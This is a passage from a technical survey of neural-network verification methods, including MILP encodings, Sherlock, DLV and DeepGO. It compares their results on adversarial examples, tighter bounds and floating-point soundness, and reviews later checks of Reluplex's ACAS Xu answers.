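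| Fischetti and Jo | Smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label | Two MILPs per node | CPLEX 12.7 | 70 in the main tests |

The node counts are a poor ranking of the methods, because the questions and the networks differ so much in difficulty.

### Which outputs a network can produce

Lomuscio and Maganti asked whether any input in a given set leads to an output in another given set. They proved that the answer is yes exactly when the corresponding MILP has a solution, so the MILP needs no objective function. Reluplex and Planet answer the same kind of query.

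Floating-point rounding could make the solver miss a real solution, so the encoding allows small constraint violations. The solver minimises their sum, and a solution counts if the sum is at most 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for networks with binary inputs. The solver may therefore report an output that the network narrowly fails to produce, but the user can check this by running the network on the input the solver found.

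Their main example was a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its four inputs were the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It had three hidden layers of 16 nodes and two outputs, one scoring each push. They checked four properties, such as whether pushing right scores clearly higher than pushing left when the pole leans right.

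Three of the properties held. The first concerned a single state, so running the network once would also have settled it. The fourth covered a wider range of states near the left end of the track, and the solver found a violation in under a second. In the violating state, the cart was close to the end of the track and still moving left, and the pole leaned slightly to the right, but the network pushed left.

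They also tested larger networks, using a desktop computer:

| Task | Layer sizes, from input to output | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | up to 0.04 |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | up to 0.06 |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | up to 0.65 |
| Acrobot (a two-part swinging arm) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 0.48 to 47.28 |
| Classifying Reuters news articles | 1,000, 512, 46 | 40.30 |
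| Reading digits | 4,608, 128, 10 | 8.54 |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs for the news articles, and left out the convolutional part of the network for the digits. In both cases they asked the solver to find an input for an output they already knew to be possible, so neither test involved proving that an output is impossible. They presented both only as tests of scale.

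Dutta and colleagues wanted the full range of an output, for example to show that a network controlling a car never commands more throttle than the engine allows. A single MILP can compute the maximum, but they considered this expensive. Their tool Sherlock therefore uses the MILP solver only to escape from places where a faster local search gets stuck:

1. Sherlock picks a random permitted input.
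2. It computes the gradient, which shows the direction in which the output rises fastest, and all the phases at that input. With the phases fixed, an LP gives the best input in the same linear region. Sherlock repeats this step until the output stops improving.
3. It asks the MILP solver whether any permitted input gives an output that is higher by at least a small tolerance, set at 0.001.
4. If there is one, Sherlock returns to the local search from that input. If there is none, the current value plus the tolerance is a proven upper limit.

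Each call to the MILP solver either ends the search or raises the output by at least 0.001, so Sherlock must eventually stop. It finds the lower limit the same way, but lowers the output instead.

Fischetti and Jo also suggested improving a solution from gradient descent with MILP techniques. They pointed out an advantage of neural networks here. In many big-M problems it is hard to find any solution at all, but running a network on any permitted input immediately gives values for all the variables. (This is no longer guaranteed once the user adds a condition on the output, such as a wrong label.)

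In Sherlock's results, the number of nodes was a poor guide to difficulty. On networks with two inputs that Dutta and colleagues had trained to imitate known functions, Sherlock took 1.9 seconds for 100 hidden nodes and just under 10 minutes for 1,500. They also generated networks with random weights, ten inputs and only 250 hidden nodes, and allowed 20 minutes for each. Sherlock solved 99 out of 100 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 at 20% and none at 50%.

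Two applications were closer to practical use. For a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden nodes, Sherlock found that the control signal always lies between about -2.69 and 3.00. For a digit-reading network with 350 hidden nodes, it computed the range of all ten scores when the pixels in a 5 × 10 block in one corner of an image could vary. The score for the correct digit, 5, was always at least 9.62, and no other score exceeded 5.71, so the label could not change.

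This test can prove that a label is impossible but not that it is possible, although Dutta and colleagues claim that a label is possible if and only if the ranges allow it. The ranges can overlap even when the correct score is higher for every input. To settle such a case, the user would have to compute the range of the difference between the two scores.

### The smallest change that alters a label

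For a single image, the natural objective is to minimise the distance to an image with a different label. If that distance is the total change across all pixels, the objective contains absolute values, which aren't linear. The groups used the standard fix of giving each pixel an extra variable that must be at least as large as both the change and its negative. Since the solver minimises the sum of these variables, each one equals the absolute change in its pixel at the optimum.

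Tjeng and Tedrake tested two digit-classification networks, one with hidden layers of 40 and 20 nodes and one with three hidden layers of 24. Both classified about 97% of test images correctly. For ten images, one per digit, they computed the smallest total change needed to produce each of the nine other labels. Some of the changes affected only one pixel.

The hardest of these problems took over 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours, on a four-core desktop computer. The solver spent most of that time proving that no closer image exists. In each of the ten slowest runs on the larger network, after 300 seconds it had already found an image within 10% of the minimum distance. Someone who only needs a good adversarial example could stop there. Tjeng and Tedrake reported that even their slowest run took less time than Reluplex typically took on a network of the same size.

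They also considered the objection that nobody will alter individual pixels of a natural image in this way. They replaced the free changes with blur, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of the 5 × 5 block around it. The solver chooses one set of weights for the whole image. Blurring is linear in these weights, so the problem remains a MILP. It was also much faster to solve, and they could test the first 50 images of each digit.

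Blur could produce the chosen wrong label in only 43% of cases on the first network and 47% on the second. For a small fraction of the images, the solver proved that no blur of this kind changes the label at all. Such proofs cover only the changes the user permits, so a different type of blur could still cause an error.

Fischetti and Jo came to the problem from optimisation research, and called their paper a feasibility study because such problems are hard for MILP solvers. They looked for changes to an image that would make the network misread the digit as the true one plus five, modulo 10 (so 0 had to be read as 5, and 6 as 1), with a score at least 20% higher than any other digit's. On a network with 24 hidden nodes, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. When they limited the change to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the solver had to change more pixels.

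They used the same model to find the image that most strongly activates a particular hidden node. To see what a node responds to, researchers usually search for such images with gradient methods, which can stop at a local optimum. CPLEX found the provably best image for each node within a second. None of the images showed a recognisable pattern.

Cheng and colleagues asked a much broader question. Their measure of how much sensor error a network tolerates covers every possible input. For each class m, they defined it as follows:

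- The original input can be anything that the network assigns to m with confidence, meaning that m is at least α times as probable as any other class.
- The changed input must make at least k other classes as probable as m or more so. They used k = 2 in the experiments.
- The measure is the smallest total change that leads from one to the other.

Any smaller total change is safe for every confident input. Both the original and the changed input are variables, so the MILP must encode the network's behaviour on both. This is harder than starting from a fixed image, which would determine half of the phases in advance.

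The tolerated change depends strongly on α. In a network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden nodes, trained to play a simple game, this change was 0.15 for α = 1.1 and 1.27 for α = 1.7. Cheng and colleagues write that with α = 25, the class must have a probability above 0.95. That is correct for two classes, but with ten classes the probability could be as low as 0.74 if the other nine are equally probable.

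The largest networks for which they computed the measure had 70 hidden nodes and made driving decisions in simulated highway traffic. The runs took between 86 seconds and 37 minutes, with the work divided into 360 parallel parts. To keep the runs feasible, they sometimes had to set α high, in one case to 78. The result then covers only inputs on which the network is very confident, which may exclude the situations that matter most to a sensor designer.

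### What tighter bounds achieved

All of these searches are faster when the solver starts with narrower bounds. Cheng and colleagues first used interval arithmetic, which treats the nodes in a layer as independent. For harder problems, they also computed each node's bounds by solving a small MILP over the preceding two layers, and told CPLEX to split on nodes in the earliest layers first.

They report a speed-up of about a hundred times over a plain encoding. Their published times, from queries about single inputs with a one-hour limit, are more mixed. These are some of the results for digit-reading networks, in seconds:

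| Hidden nodes | Digit | Permitted change | Result | M = 10,000 | Interval bounds | MILP bounds and branching order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.075 | Proved | 478 | 187 | 35 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.025 | Proved | 517 | 764 | 41 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | Violated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.025 | Proved | timed out | timed out | 54 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.05 | Violated | timed out | 261 | 3,198 |

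The full method was at most about 14 times as fast as the plain encoding when both finished. When the plain encoding timed out, the speed-up was at least 66 times in the best case and could have been well over a hundred.

Interval bounds alone helped little. Of the five queries that the plain encoding took more than 100 seconds to finish, one ran faster with interval bounds and four ran slower. CPLEX may already have been deriving similar bounds from M = 10,000. Fischetti and Jo note that modern solvers do this automatically, although not very accurately.

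The MILP bounds helped with proofs but not with finding violations. For every digit query with a violation, a simpler encoding found it faster, because the solver could find a suitable input without narrow bounds and the preprocessing only added time. On a network with 200 hidden nodes, adding threads shortened the search up to 32 threads, but 64 gave no further improvement.

Fischetti and Jo measured the benefit of tighter bounds more systematically. They went through the network layer by layer, using the bounds already found for earlier layers, and solved two MILPs for each node with a five-minute limit on each MILP. They then searched for adversarial examples on 100 images per network, with and without the new bounds, limiting each search to 300 seconds on a laptop.

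| Hidden nodes | Layers | Solved with basic bounds | Solved with tighter bounds | Average time, basic | Average time, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 48 | 6 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 | 4 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 | 5 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 | 5 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

The averages count a timeout as 300 seconds, so they understate the difference on the larger networks. They also leave out the time for computing the bounds. This is reasonable if the user has many images to check, because the bounds hold for every possible image and need computing only once. Computing them took an hour or more for networks with 104 and 186 hidden nodes, though.

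Bounds that hold for every image are necessarily wide, so in the revised MIT paper Tjeng and colleagues compute new bounds for each image, considering only the changes permitted to that image. To tighten these bounds, their verifier tries interval arithmetic first, solves an LP if the phase is still undecided, and can use a MILP as a last resort. A MILP can take a very long time to solve, and Cheng and colleagues thought that its bounds were correct only if the solver ran to the end. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that the solver keeps a proven bound throughout the search, so the user can stop it at any time and use that bound.

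The revised verifier could handle much larger networks. These are its results for digit-reading networks trained to resist changes, when each pixel could change by up to 0.1:

| Training method | ReLUs | ReLUs with undecided phase, on average | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising a bound on the worst-case error | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Minimising a bound on the worst-case error | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
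| Training on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Minimising a different bound on the worst-case error | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

Verification time depends far more on the number of undecided phases than on the size of the network. For the network in the second row, the verifier settled over 95% of the images without splitting on any node. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate lower and upper bounds with a single constant, the average time for that network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

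Speed also depended on the solver. On the same network, the free solver Cbc took 18.9 seconds on average, while GLPK, which Planet also uses, took 35.8 seconds and timed out on almost 4% of the images.

With Gurobi, the verifier reached a definite answer for every test image on this network. It found that 4.38% of the images were either already misclassified or could be misclassified after a permitted change. A strong attack had found errors for only 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had shown that the figure was at most 5.82%.

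These networks were unusually easy to verify because training for robustness also tends to fix the phases of many nodes near each image. Simplifying a network can speed up verification too. In the 500-node network, setting 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero reduced the average time from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

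### Tighter encodings

Besides narrower bounds, a tighter encoding can also improve the first LP. An encoding can be tighter than the triangle if it uses the separate terms of the weighted sum c. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* uses them to give the tightest possible encoding of a single ReLU that adds only one 0-1 variable, but this encoding needs exponentially many constraints. An older type of encoding is equally tight but adds new variables for every input of the node.

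Even an ideal encoding of each node doesn't make the whole network easy. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the relaxed problem can still combine phases of different nodes that never occur together. The survey adds that the leading verifiers no longer rely on compact MILP encodings alone. The big-M encoding is still used as a baseline. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for better MILP formulations, and its standard version for neural networks is a big-M encoding with a separate constant for each node, computed by interval arithmetic.

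## DLV: searching discretised neighbourhoods layer by layer

Reluplex, Planet and the MILP verifiers encode the whole network as constraints, so they become slow when many nodes could be in either phase. Huang and colleagues at Oxford built DLV to check image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of nodes or more. It therefore runs the network on a finite set of points around one image, and uses the SMT solver Z3 only for smaller problems that link one layer to the next.

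### The case for a grid

Nobody can specify how a network should recognise a car in a photograph the way aviation experts could specify the behaviour of an ACAS Xu network, because the only standard is what a person would see. Huang and colleagues therefore checked only local robustness, one image at a time. They assumed that each image is surrounded by a region of images that a person would label the same way, for example because they differ only by a scratch, the weather or a slightly different camera angle. The network should also give all of these images the same label.

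A search over separate points suits images because digital images are already discrete. Each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a search in steps of 1 could in principle try every image in the region, but in practice there are far too many. If each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ combinations. Most of DLV's design is meant to reduce the number of points it examines.

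The user also has to decide which changes the network should withstand. In *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, a talk about the group's work, Kwiatkowska (2018) called defining meaningful regions and changes the main challenge.

### Regions, manipulations and ladders

DLV can search in any layer. The values that a layer's nodes take for a given input are called its activation, and in the input layer the activation is the image itself. Huang and colleagues define three terms for each layer:

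- A **region** is a set of activations around the image's own activation. The network is safe for that image and region if every activation in the region leads to the same label.
- A **manipulation** moves one activation to another, for example by raising two of its values by a fixed step. The two activations are opposite corners of a box.
- A **ladder** is a chain of activations that starts at the image's own. A manipulation leads from each activation to the next, and one more would leave the region.

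Together the ladders form a tree, which must include every permitted manipulation at every point, and the boxes must cover the whole region. The network is safe with respect to the manipulations if the label stays the same along every ladder.

Two theorems connect this finite check to the whole region. The first is that a network that is safe for the whole region is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations. The second is the converse, but it requires the manipulations to be minimal. A manipulation is minimal if no smaller manipulation leads to an intermediate point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. When the two ends of a minimal manipulation have the same label, the verifier doesn't need to check the points between them.

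The toy network from earlier, which computes |x|, shows why the condition matters. Suppose a classifier labels x "far" if |x| is at least 0.5 and "near" otherwise. The given input is -0.6, the region runs from -1 to 1, and the only manipulations add or subtract 1.2. The only other point the search can reach within the region is 0.6. Both points are "far", so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations, although every x between -0.5 and 0.5 is "near". With steps of 0.6, the search also reaches 0, which is "near", and so finds the change of label. These steps are minimal because every point along a step has the same label as one of its two ends, even though the label changes partway through some steps.

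The smallest possible change to an image is one unit in one pixel, so a search in steps of that size would meet the condition. Huang and colleagues call this search exhaustive but impractical. For larger steps, they consider it intractable to determine whether a set of manipulations is minimal in a deep network.

### Moving to deeper layers

Instead of proving minimality, DLV makes its manipulations finer as it moves through the network. It repeats three steps, starting from a layer that the user chooses:

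1. It selects a region in the current layer. When mapped back to the previous layer, this region must cover the one DLV has just searched.
2. It selects manipulations that can reproduce each of the previous layer's manipulations as a sequence of steps.
3. It checks the labels along the ladders. If a label changes, DLV stops with a possible counterexample. Otherwise it continues to the next layer, until it reaches the output.

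The first condition ensures that a network that is safe for the new region is also safe for the previous one. A third theorem gives the same result for safety with respect to manipulations, given the second condition. A deeper search can therefore confirm an earlier result or overturn it. Huang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that deeper layers gradually transform images until a linear classifier can separate the classes.

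DLV uses Z3 to help choose the regions and manipulations. For a region, Z3 checks whether the new region, mapped back to the previous layer, contains every activation in the previous region. DLV enlarges the new region until it does. For the manipulations, Z3 checks whether, for every activation in the previous region and every manipulation of it, some chain of steps in the new layer leads to the same result. Both conditions are formulas of linear arithmetic with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

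Z3 also maps points in a hidden layer back to images. It searches for values in the preceding layer that would produce the given point and lie within that layer's region, then repeats this until it reaches the input. For a max-pooling node, DLV replaces only the largest input and keeps the original values of the others. For nodes with an S-shaped function, it applies the inverse function directly.

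DLV then runs the network on the resulting image to get its label. One image per activation is enough, because all images that produce the same activation in a layer also get the same label. If Z3 finds no image, DLV discards the activation, since a region in a hidden layer can contain activations that no image produces.

If the user has set a region around the original image, an image found this way must also lie in that region to count as a counterexample. If the user starts in a hidden layer and sets no region for the input, DLV accepts any image that produces the activation and has a different label, with no preset limit on how much the pixels can change.

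### A two-dimensional example

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the full method on a network that decides whether a point in a plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and it was more than 99% accurate.

The given input is (3.59, 1.11), and the region extends by 1.0 in each direction, from 2.59 to 4.59 and from 0.11 to 2.11. With steps of 1.0, the search in the input layer covers a three-by-three grid of points centred on the given input. The network gives all nine points the same label, so it is safe with respect to these manipulations. But the curve crosses the region, and some points between the nine have the other label.

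DLV then moves to the first hidden layer and selects nodes 17 and 19 of the 20. It lets their values vary by up to 3.6 and 3.52 respectively, and chooses manipulations fine enough to reproduce those in the input layer. Mapped back to the plane, the new points lie between and around the original nine. The network gives one of them the other label, so DLV reports that the network is unsafe.

The example shows that refinement is useful and that the first result meant little. A user who stopped after the input layer would have received a "safe" verdict for a region that contains points across the network's decision boundary, which may be misclassified. The minimality condition rules out such verdicts, but the steps of 1.0 did not meet it.

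### Shortcuts for large networks

The plane has only two dimensions. For images, Huang and colleagues reduced the search in three ways.

In the starting layer, DLV varies only the nodes whose values are furthest from the layer's average, assuming that these carry the most explicit information. In the main experiments on MNIST digits, it varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values (0.7%) in the first hidden layer. For each node selected in one layer, DLV picks the most extreme node in the next layer that depends on it, so the number of selected nodes doesn't grow. Selecting nodes by their derivatives instead was less effective.

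DLV divides the selected values into small groups, called features, and searches each one independently. In the image experiments, each feature had five values, and each value could stay the same, rise by 1 or fall by 1. With 150 values, a joint search would have to cover 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. Searching 30 features separately reduces this to 30 × 3⁵, or 7,290. However, the search can miss a label change that requires a particular combination of values from several features.

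DLV also has to choose the order of the features. A single-path search follows one fixed order, while a multi-path search tries many. The multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences and concentrates on the most promising ones. This search is certain to find the best sequence only if the sampling continues indefinitely.

When DLV required each manipulation to be reproduced exactly in the next layer, the steps often became so small that the search took too long. It therefore refines manipulations only approximately, accepting a chain of steps if the target lies inside the box of the last step and that step is at most a set precision in length. The precision was 0.1 for the points in the plane and 1.0 for all the image networks.

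### What the image experiments found

The experiments ran on a laptop. Most were searches for a counterexample, and only a few were attempts to prove that none existed.

| Network | Starting layer | Values DLV could vary | Type of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | Input | 2 of 2 | Exhaustive over the chosen steps |
| MNIST digits | First hidden | Up to 40 of 21,632 | Continued to the output layer without a label change |
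| MNIST digits | First hidden | Up to 75, 150 or 450 of 21,632 | For counterexamples |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | First hidden | Up to 500 | For counterexamples |
| German traffic signs | First hidden | Up to 1,000 | For counterexamples, along many paths |
| ImageNet photographs | Second | Up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 | For counterexamples, with one image reported safe |

The MNIST network had 12 layers and 600,810 parameters, and classified over 99% of test images correctly. DLV could usually change the label by altering no more than 100 values in the first hidden layer, and sometimes fewer than 30. The search took up to several minutes per image. When Huang and colleagues limited the changes to 40 values, DLV could check every layer and report the network safe. Of the image experiments, this came closest to verification, but the result covers only changes to the selected values in steps of 1,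 and depends on the shortcuts above.

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the network for it had about 1.25 million parameters. In one example, the number of values that could change rose gradually from 25 to 145. The network labelled every image a ship except the last, which it labelled a truck. Finding a counterexample took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. The changes were visible to people, unlike the imperceptible ones usually associated with adversarial examples.

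On the traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. The network's confidence was 100% for the original label and 79% for the new one. DLV took only seconds to make the network misclassify a speed limit of 80 as one of 30, with 99% confidence.

The largest network was VGG16, which has over 138 million parameters and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV made it label a street sign as a birdhouse by changing 6,346 values in the second layer, or 0.2% of them. For another street sign, DLV found no counterexample with up to 20,000 changes. Huang and colleagues report this image as safe, but a single-path search that varies 0.6% of a layer's values is weak evidence of that.

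The DLV paper states that verification time grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images. DLV worked on much larger networks than Reluplex, but because of this limit it was mainly a way to find errors in them. Whether it counts as an exact verifier depends on how one treats the minimality condition.

### Comparison with two attack methods

Most of the runs were searches for counterexamples, so Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two methods designed to find them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels at once by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) calculates how strongly each pixel affects the scores and changes the most influential pixels first.

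They ran all three on 500 random MNIST images, with DLV using single-path search in the first hidden layer. The distances in the table are averages over the images on which each method succeeded.

| Method | Setting | Label changed | Euclidean distance (L²) | Total change (L¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 per pixel | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | 0.2 per pixel | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | 0.4 per pixel | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
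| DLV | Up to 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | Up to 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | Up to 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | 0.1 per pixel | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | 0.4 per pixel | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

JSMA clearly found the smallest changes. At success rates of about 98%, DLV came second on both total change and Euclidean distance. At success rates of 70% to 80%, DLV's total change was half that of FGSM, but its Euclidean distance was larger, probably because DLV makes larger changes to fewer pixels. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image and JSMA took about ten, but JSMA looked for a separate counterexample for each class in that time.

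When DLV reached its limit without changing the label, it reported failure and returned the last image it had tried. For 21% of the images, it found no counterexample with up to 150 values. This doesn't show that the network was safe for those images, and with 450 values DLV changed the label of nearly all of them.

A multi-path search can find smaller changes. JSMA and DLV both made the network classify one image of a 7 as a 3, and each could change a pixel by its full range. DLV's image was closer to the original, at a Euclidean distance of 0.14 compared with 0.17 for JSMA. If these distances are averages over all pixels, as the figures suggest, DLV changed about 15 pixels and JSMA about 23. Kwiatkowska later summarised the comparison as showing that DLV can find examples with a smaller average distance than JSMA. This is true of this one image, but over 500 images JSMA had the smaller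 average distance.

### What the group did next

The Oxford group's next two methods replaced minimality with a condition on how fast the network's output can change. A network is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, of the change in its input. Given this constant, a verifier can calculate how widely it can space grid points without missing a change of label.

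*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017; presented at TACAS 2018) used this idea for a search that doesn't need access to the network's weights. It describes the search as a game in which one player picks a visually prominent part of the image and the other picks the pixels to change there. If the grid is fine enough and no image on it is a counterexample, there is none between the grid points either. The paper gives the largest grid spacing that guarantees this as 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of label.

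This limit is correct when only one value varies. When several do, the middle of each grid cell is further from the nearest grid point than the paper's argument allows for, at least with the distance it uses, so the step would have to be smaller. The paper also suggests estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which could make the limit too large. A complete search is infeasible in any case, because the paper estimates that the game has around 1000²⁰ states even for small images.

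The method found errors quickly. On a network that had won a traffic-light recognition competition, it changed the label in about 0.3 seconds per image by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values. It also caused the network to classify as green all 500 images that the network had not already classified as green. A longer paper, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), added lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterexample. The first version had computed only upper bounds.

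Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska dropped the grid in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (IJCAI 2018). Their tool, DeepGO, computes the range of an output over a set of inputs. To find the minimum, it runs the network at a few points and uses the Lipschitz constant to bound how low the output can fall near each one. It then runs the network at the point where the output could be lowest, and repeats this until the lowest value found is close enough to the proven lower bound. It finds the maximum in the same way.

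In one test of DeepGO, eight pixels in an image of a 0 could take any value. The network's confidence in the correct label stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so the label could not change. The difficulty depends mainly on how many inputs vary, and DeepGO handled networks with up to 19 layers. On six small networks with two inputs, it was on average 36 times as fast as Sherlock, based on Sherlock's published times, although two of the networks account for most of that difference. To save time, DeepGO can estimate the Lipschitz constant from the slopes between points it has already evaluated. If the output changes more steeply between other points, the resulting bounds can be wrong.

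## How exact each tool's answers were

In theory, Reluplex, Planet and the MILP encodings are exact for the networks they accept, while DLV's guarantee depends on an extra condition about the size of its steps. The programs were less reliable than the theory because they used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

| | Reluplex | Planet | MILP encodings | DLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node types | Linear, ReLU | Linear, ReLU, max-pooling | Linear, ReLU, in some cases max-pooling | ReLU, max-pooling, S-shaped functions |
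| Properties | Linear constraints on inputs and outputs | Linear constraints on inputs and outputs | Linear constraints, smallest distances, largest outputs | Same label throughout a region around one input |
| Meaning of UNSAT, rounding aside | No violation anywhere in the region | No violation anywhere in the region | No violation anywhere in the region | No change of label at the points searched; the whole region only if the steps are minimal |
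| Arithmetic | Double precision, with periodic error checks | Double precision, with a margin of 0.0001 | Floating point, with solver tolerances | The network's own code for labels, Z3 for links between layers |

### Whether a grid can stand for a region

Katz and colleagues objected that an UNSAT answer from DLV holds only if its finite set of points correctly represents the continuous region around the image. Reluplex covers the whole region, so it cannot miss a violation that lies between those points.

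Huang and colleagues justified the grid by noting that digital images consist of discrete pixels. If the manipulations are minimal, checking both ends of each step is enough. They also doubted that handling continuous regions would help much, citing an argument that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. That argument helps explain why a coarse search often finds violations, but it doesn't justify trusting the result when the search finds none.

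The argument from pixels is valid for an exhaustive search that starts in the input layer and moves one pixel unit at a time. Every image in the region that a camera could record is then a point on the search grid. Such a search is feasible for very small changes. For example, a computer could try all of the roughly 640 million ways to move exactly three pixels of a 28 × 28 image by one unit each. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when every pixel can move, an exhaustive search is impractical, and so is computing minimal manipulations.

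Most of DLV's image experiments instead started in the first hidden layer and changed the values of its nodes in steps of 1. The images in a region produce only finitely many combinations of node values, but these don't lie on a grid with a spacing of 1. The digit images were scaled so that each pixel ran from 0 to 1, which makes one brightness level about 0.004. Changing one pixel by that amount usually changes a hidden value by far less than 1, so a step of 1 can skip many real images.

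Huang and colleagues also argue, correctly, that refining the steps will eventually rule out adversarial examples in a discrete space, since no step needs to be smaller than one unit. In the image experiments, however, refinement stopped long before the steps were that small.

In the two-dimensional example, DLV at first reported a region as safe although the label changed inside it, which supports the objection. The inputs there are coordinates, not pixels, so the argument that pixel values are discrete doesn't apply. The network has 60 ReLUs, a fifth as many as an ACAS Xu network, and Reluplex could probably have found the label change with a single query.

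Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. Huang and colleagues describe DLV's layer-by-layer analysis as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal, where "complete" means that the search finds a misclassification if one exists. Under the definitions used here, a verifier that can miss a violation and still report the network as safe is unsound. DLV's proofs are therefore sound only if the manipulations are minimal, and Huang and colleagues had no practical way to establish that for a deep network.

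Reluplex, Planet and MILP solvers treat pixel values as continuous, so they may return a counterexample in which a pixel has the value 127.4, which no ordinary image file can store. Rounding it to 127 may restore the correct label, so a SAT answer may not correspond to any real image. An UNSAT answer proves more than the user needs, because it also covers fractional values. A search over whole pixel values in the input layer avoids fractional counterexamples.

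Ehlers is also right that DLV cannot handle general properties. It cannot determine, for example, whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500 whenever the intruder is far away. Conditions such as Ehlers's limit on how much the noise may differ between neighbouring pixels also don't fit naturally into a search along a grid. Ehlers conceded that DLV could handle larger networks, so a user in 2017 had to choose between proving something about a small network and partially searching a large one.

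### Rounding errors

Reluplex and Planet calculate in double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits of each number. Rounding can cause a false SAT or a false UNSAT answer. A false SAT answer is easy to catch by running the network on the reported input and checking whether it violates the property. A false UNSAT answer is harder to detect and more dangerous because it comes with no input to test.

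*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the 2018 paper on ReluVal, gives an example of how a small rounding error grows. Suppose a node's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the program keeps only seven decimal places. It rounds both bounds to 0. If the next weight is 1,000, the true result lies between 0.00001 and 0.00002, but the program calculates 0 and could give a false proof that the value is never positive.

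ReluVal prevents this by outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The first range becomes 0 to 0.0000001 and the second 0 to 0.0001, which contains the true values. The bounds are slightly looser, but they cannot exclude any value the network computes in exact arithmetic.

Reluplex has no such protection, and Katz and colleagues state that rebuilding the tableau does not guarantee soundness. An UNSAT answer depends on the variables' bounds as well as their values. As they describe it, the rebuild restores the coefficients of the equations, so a wrong bound that the solver derived earlier could remain afterwards.

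When Planet compares two node values during its search, it treats one as smaller only if it is lower by at least 0.0001. Ehlers considered this margin sufficient for his experiments because networks trained with Caffe, the software he used, tend not to have degenerate weights.

Yices calculates exactly, so Planet's agreement with it is reassuring, but the comparison can cover only queries that both tools finish. Yices was also practical only with the extra constraints from Planet's relaxation. Planet had calculated these in floating point, so an error in them could have caused both tools to give the same wrong answer.

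MILP solvers accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance, and large constants can magnify the resulting error. If a solver accepts p = 0.00001 as close enough to 0, and M is 10,000, the constraint d ≤ pM allows a supposedly inactive node to output d = 0.1. Such tolerances admit extra solutions, so they tend to produce false violations. False proofs are more likely to arise when rounding makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real violation.

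In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying deployed networks, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity warn that the solvers behind SMT and MILP verifiers may contain heuristics that break soundness. They cite a 2021 attack by Zombori and others, which exploited numerical weaknesses in a MILP solver to make the verifier built on it give wrong answers. Such an attack requires a specially constructed network, so it doesn't show how often the 2017 solvers were wrong about ordinary networks.

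### Whether later tools confirmed Reluplex's answers

The ACAS Xu results are a better test, because other tools later answered the same queries. The only reported disagreement is over property 2, where the ReluVal paper traced two of Reluplex's counterexamples, for networks 4_2 and 5_3, to rounding. Neither network violates the property. The original Reluplex run reported 35 violations and one proof. If it contained the same two errors, the correct count is 33 violations and three proofs.

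These counterexamples were false, and running the networks on the reported inputs should have revealed that. They also ended the search early, so they don't show whether Reluplex would have gone on to prove the property correctly.

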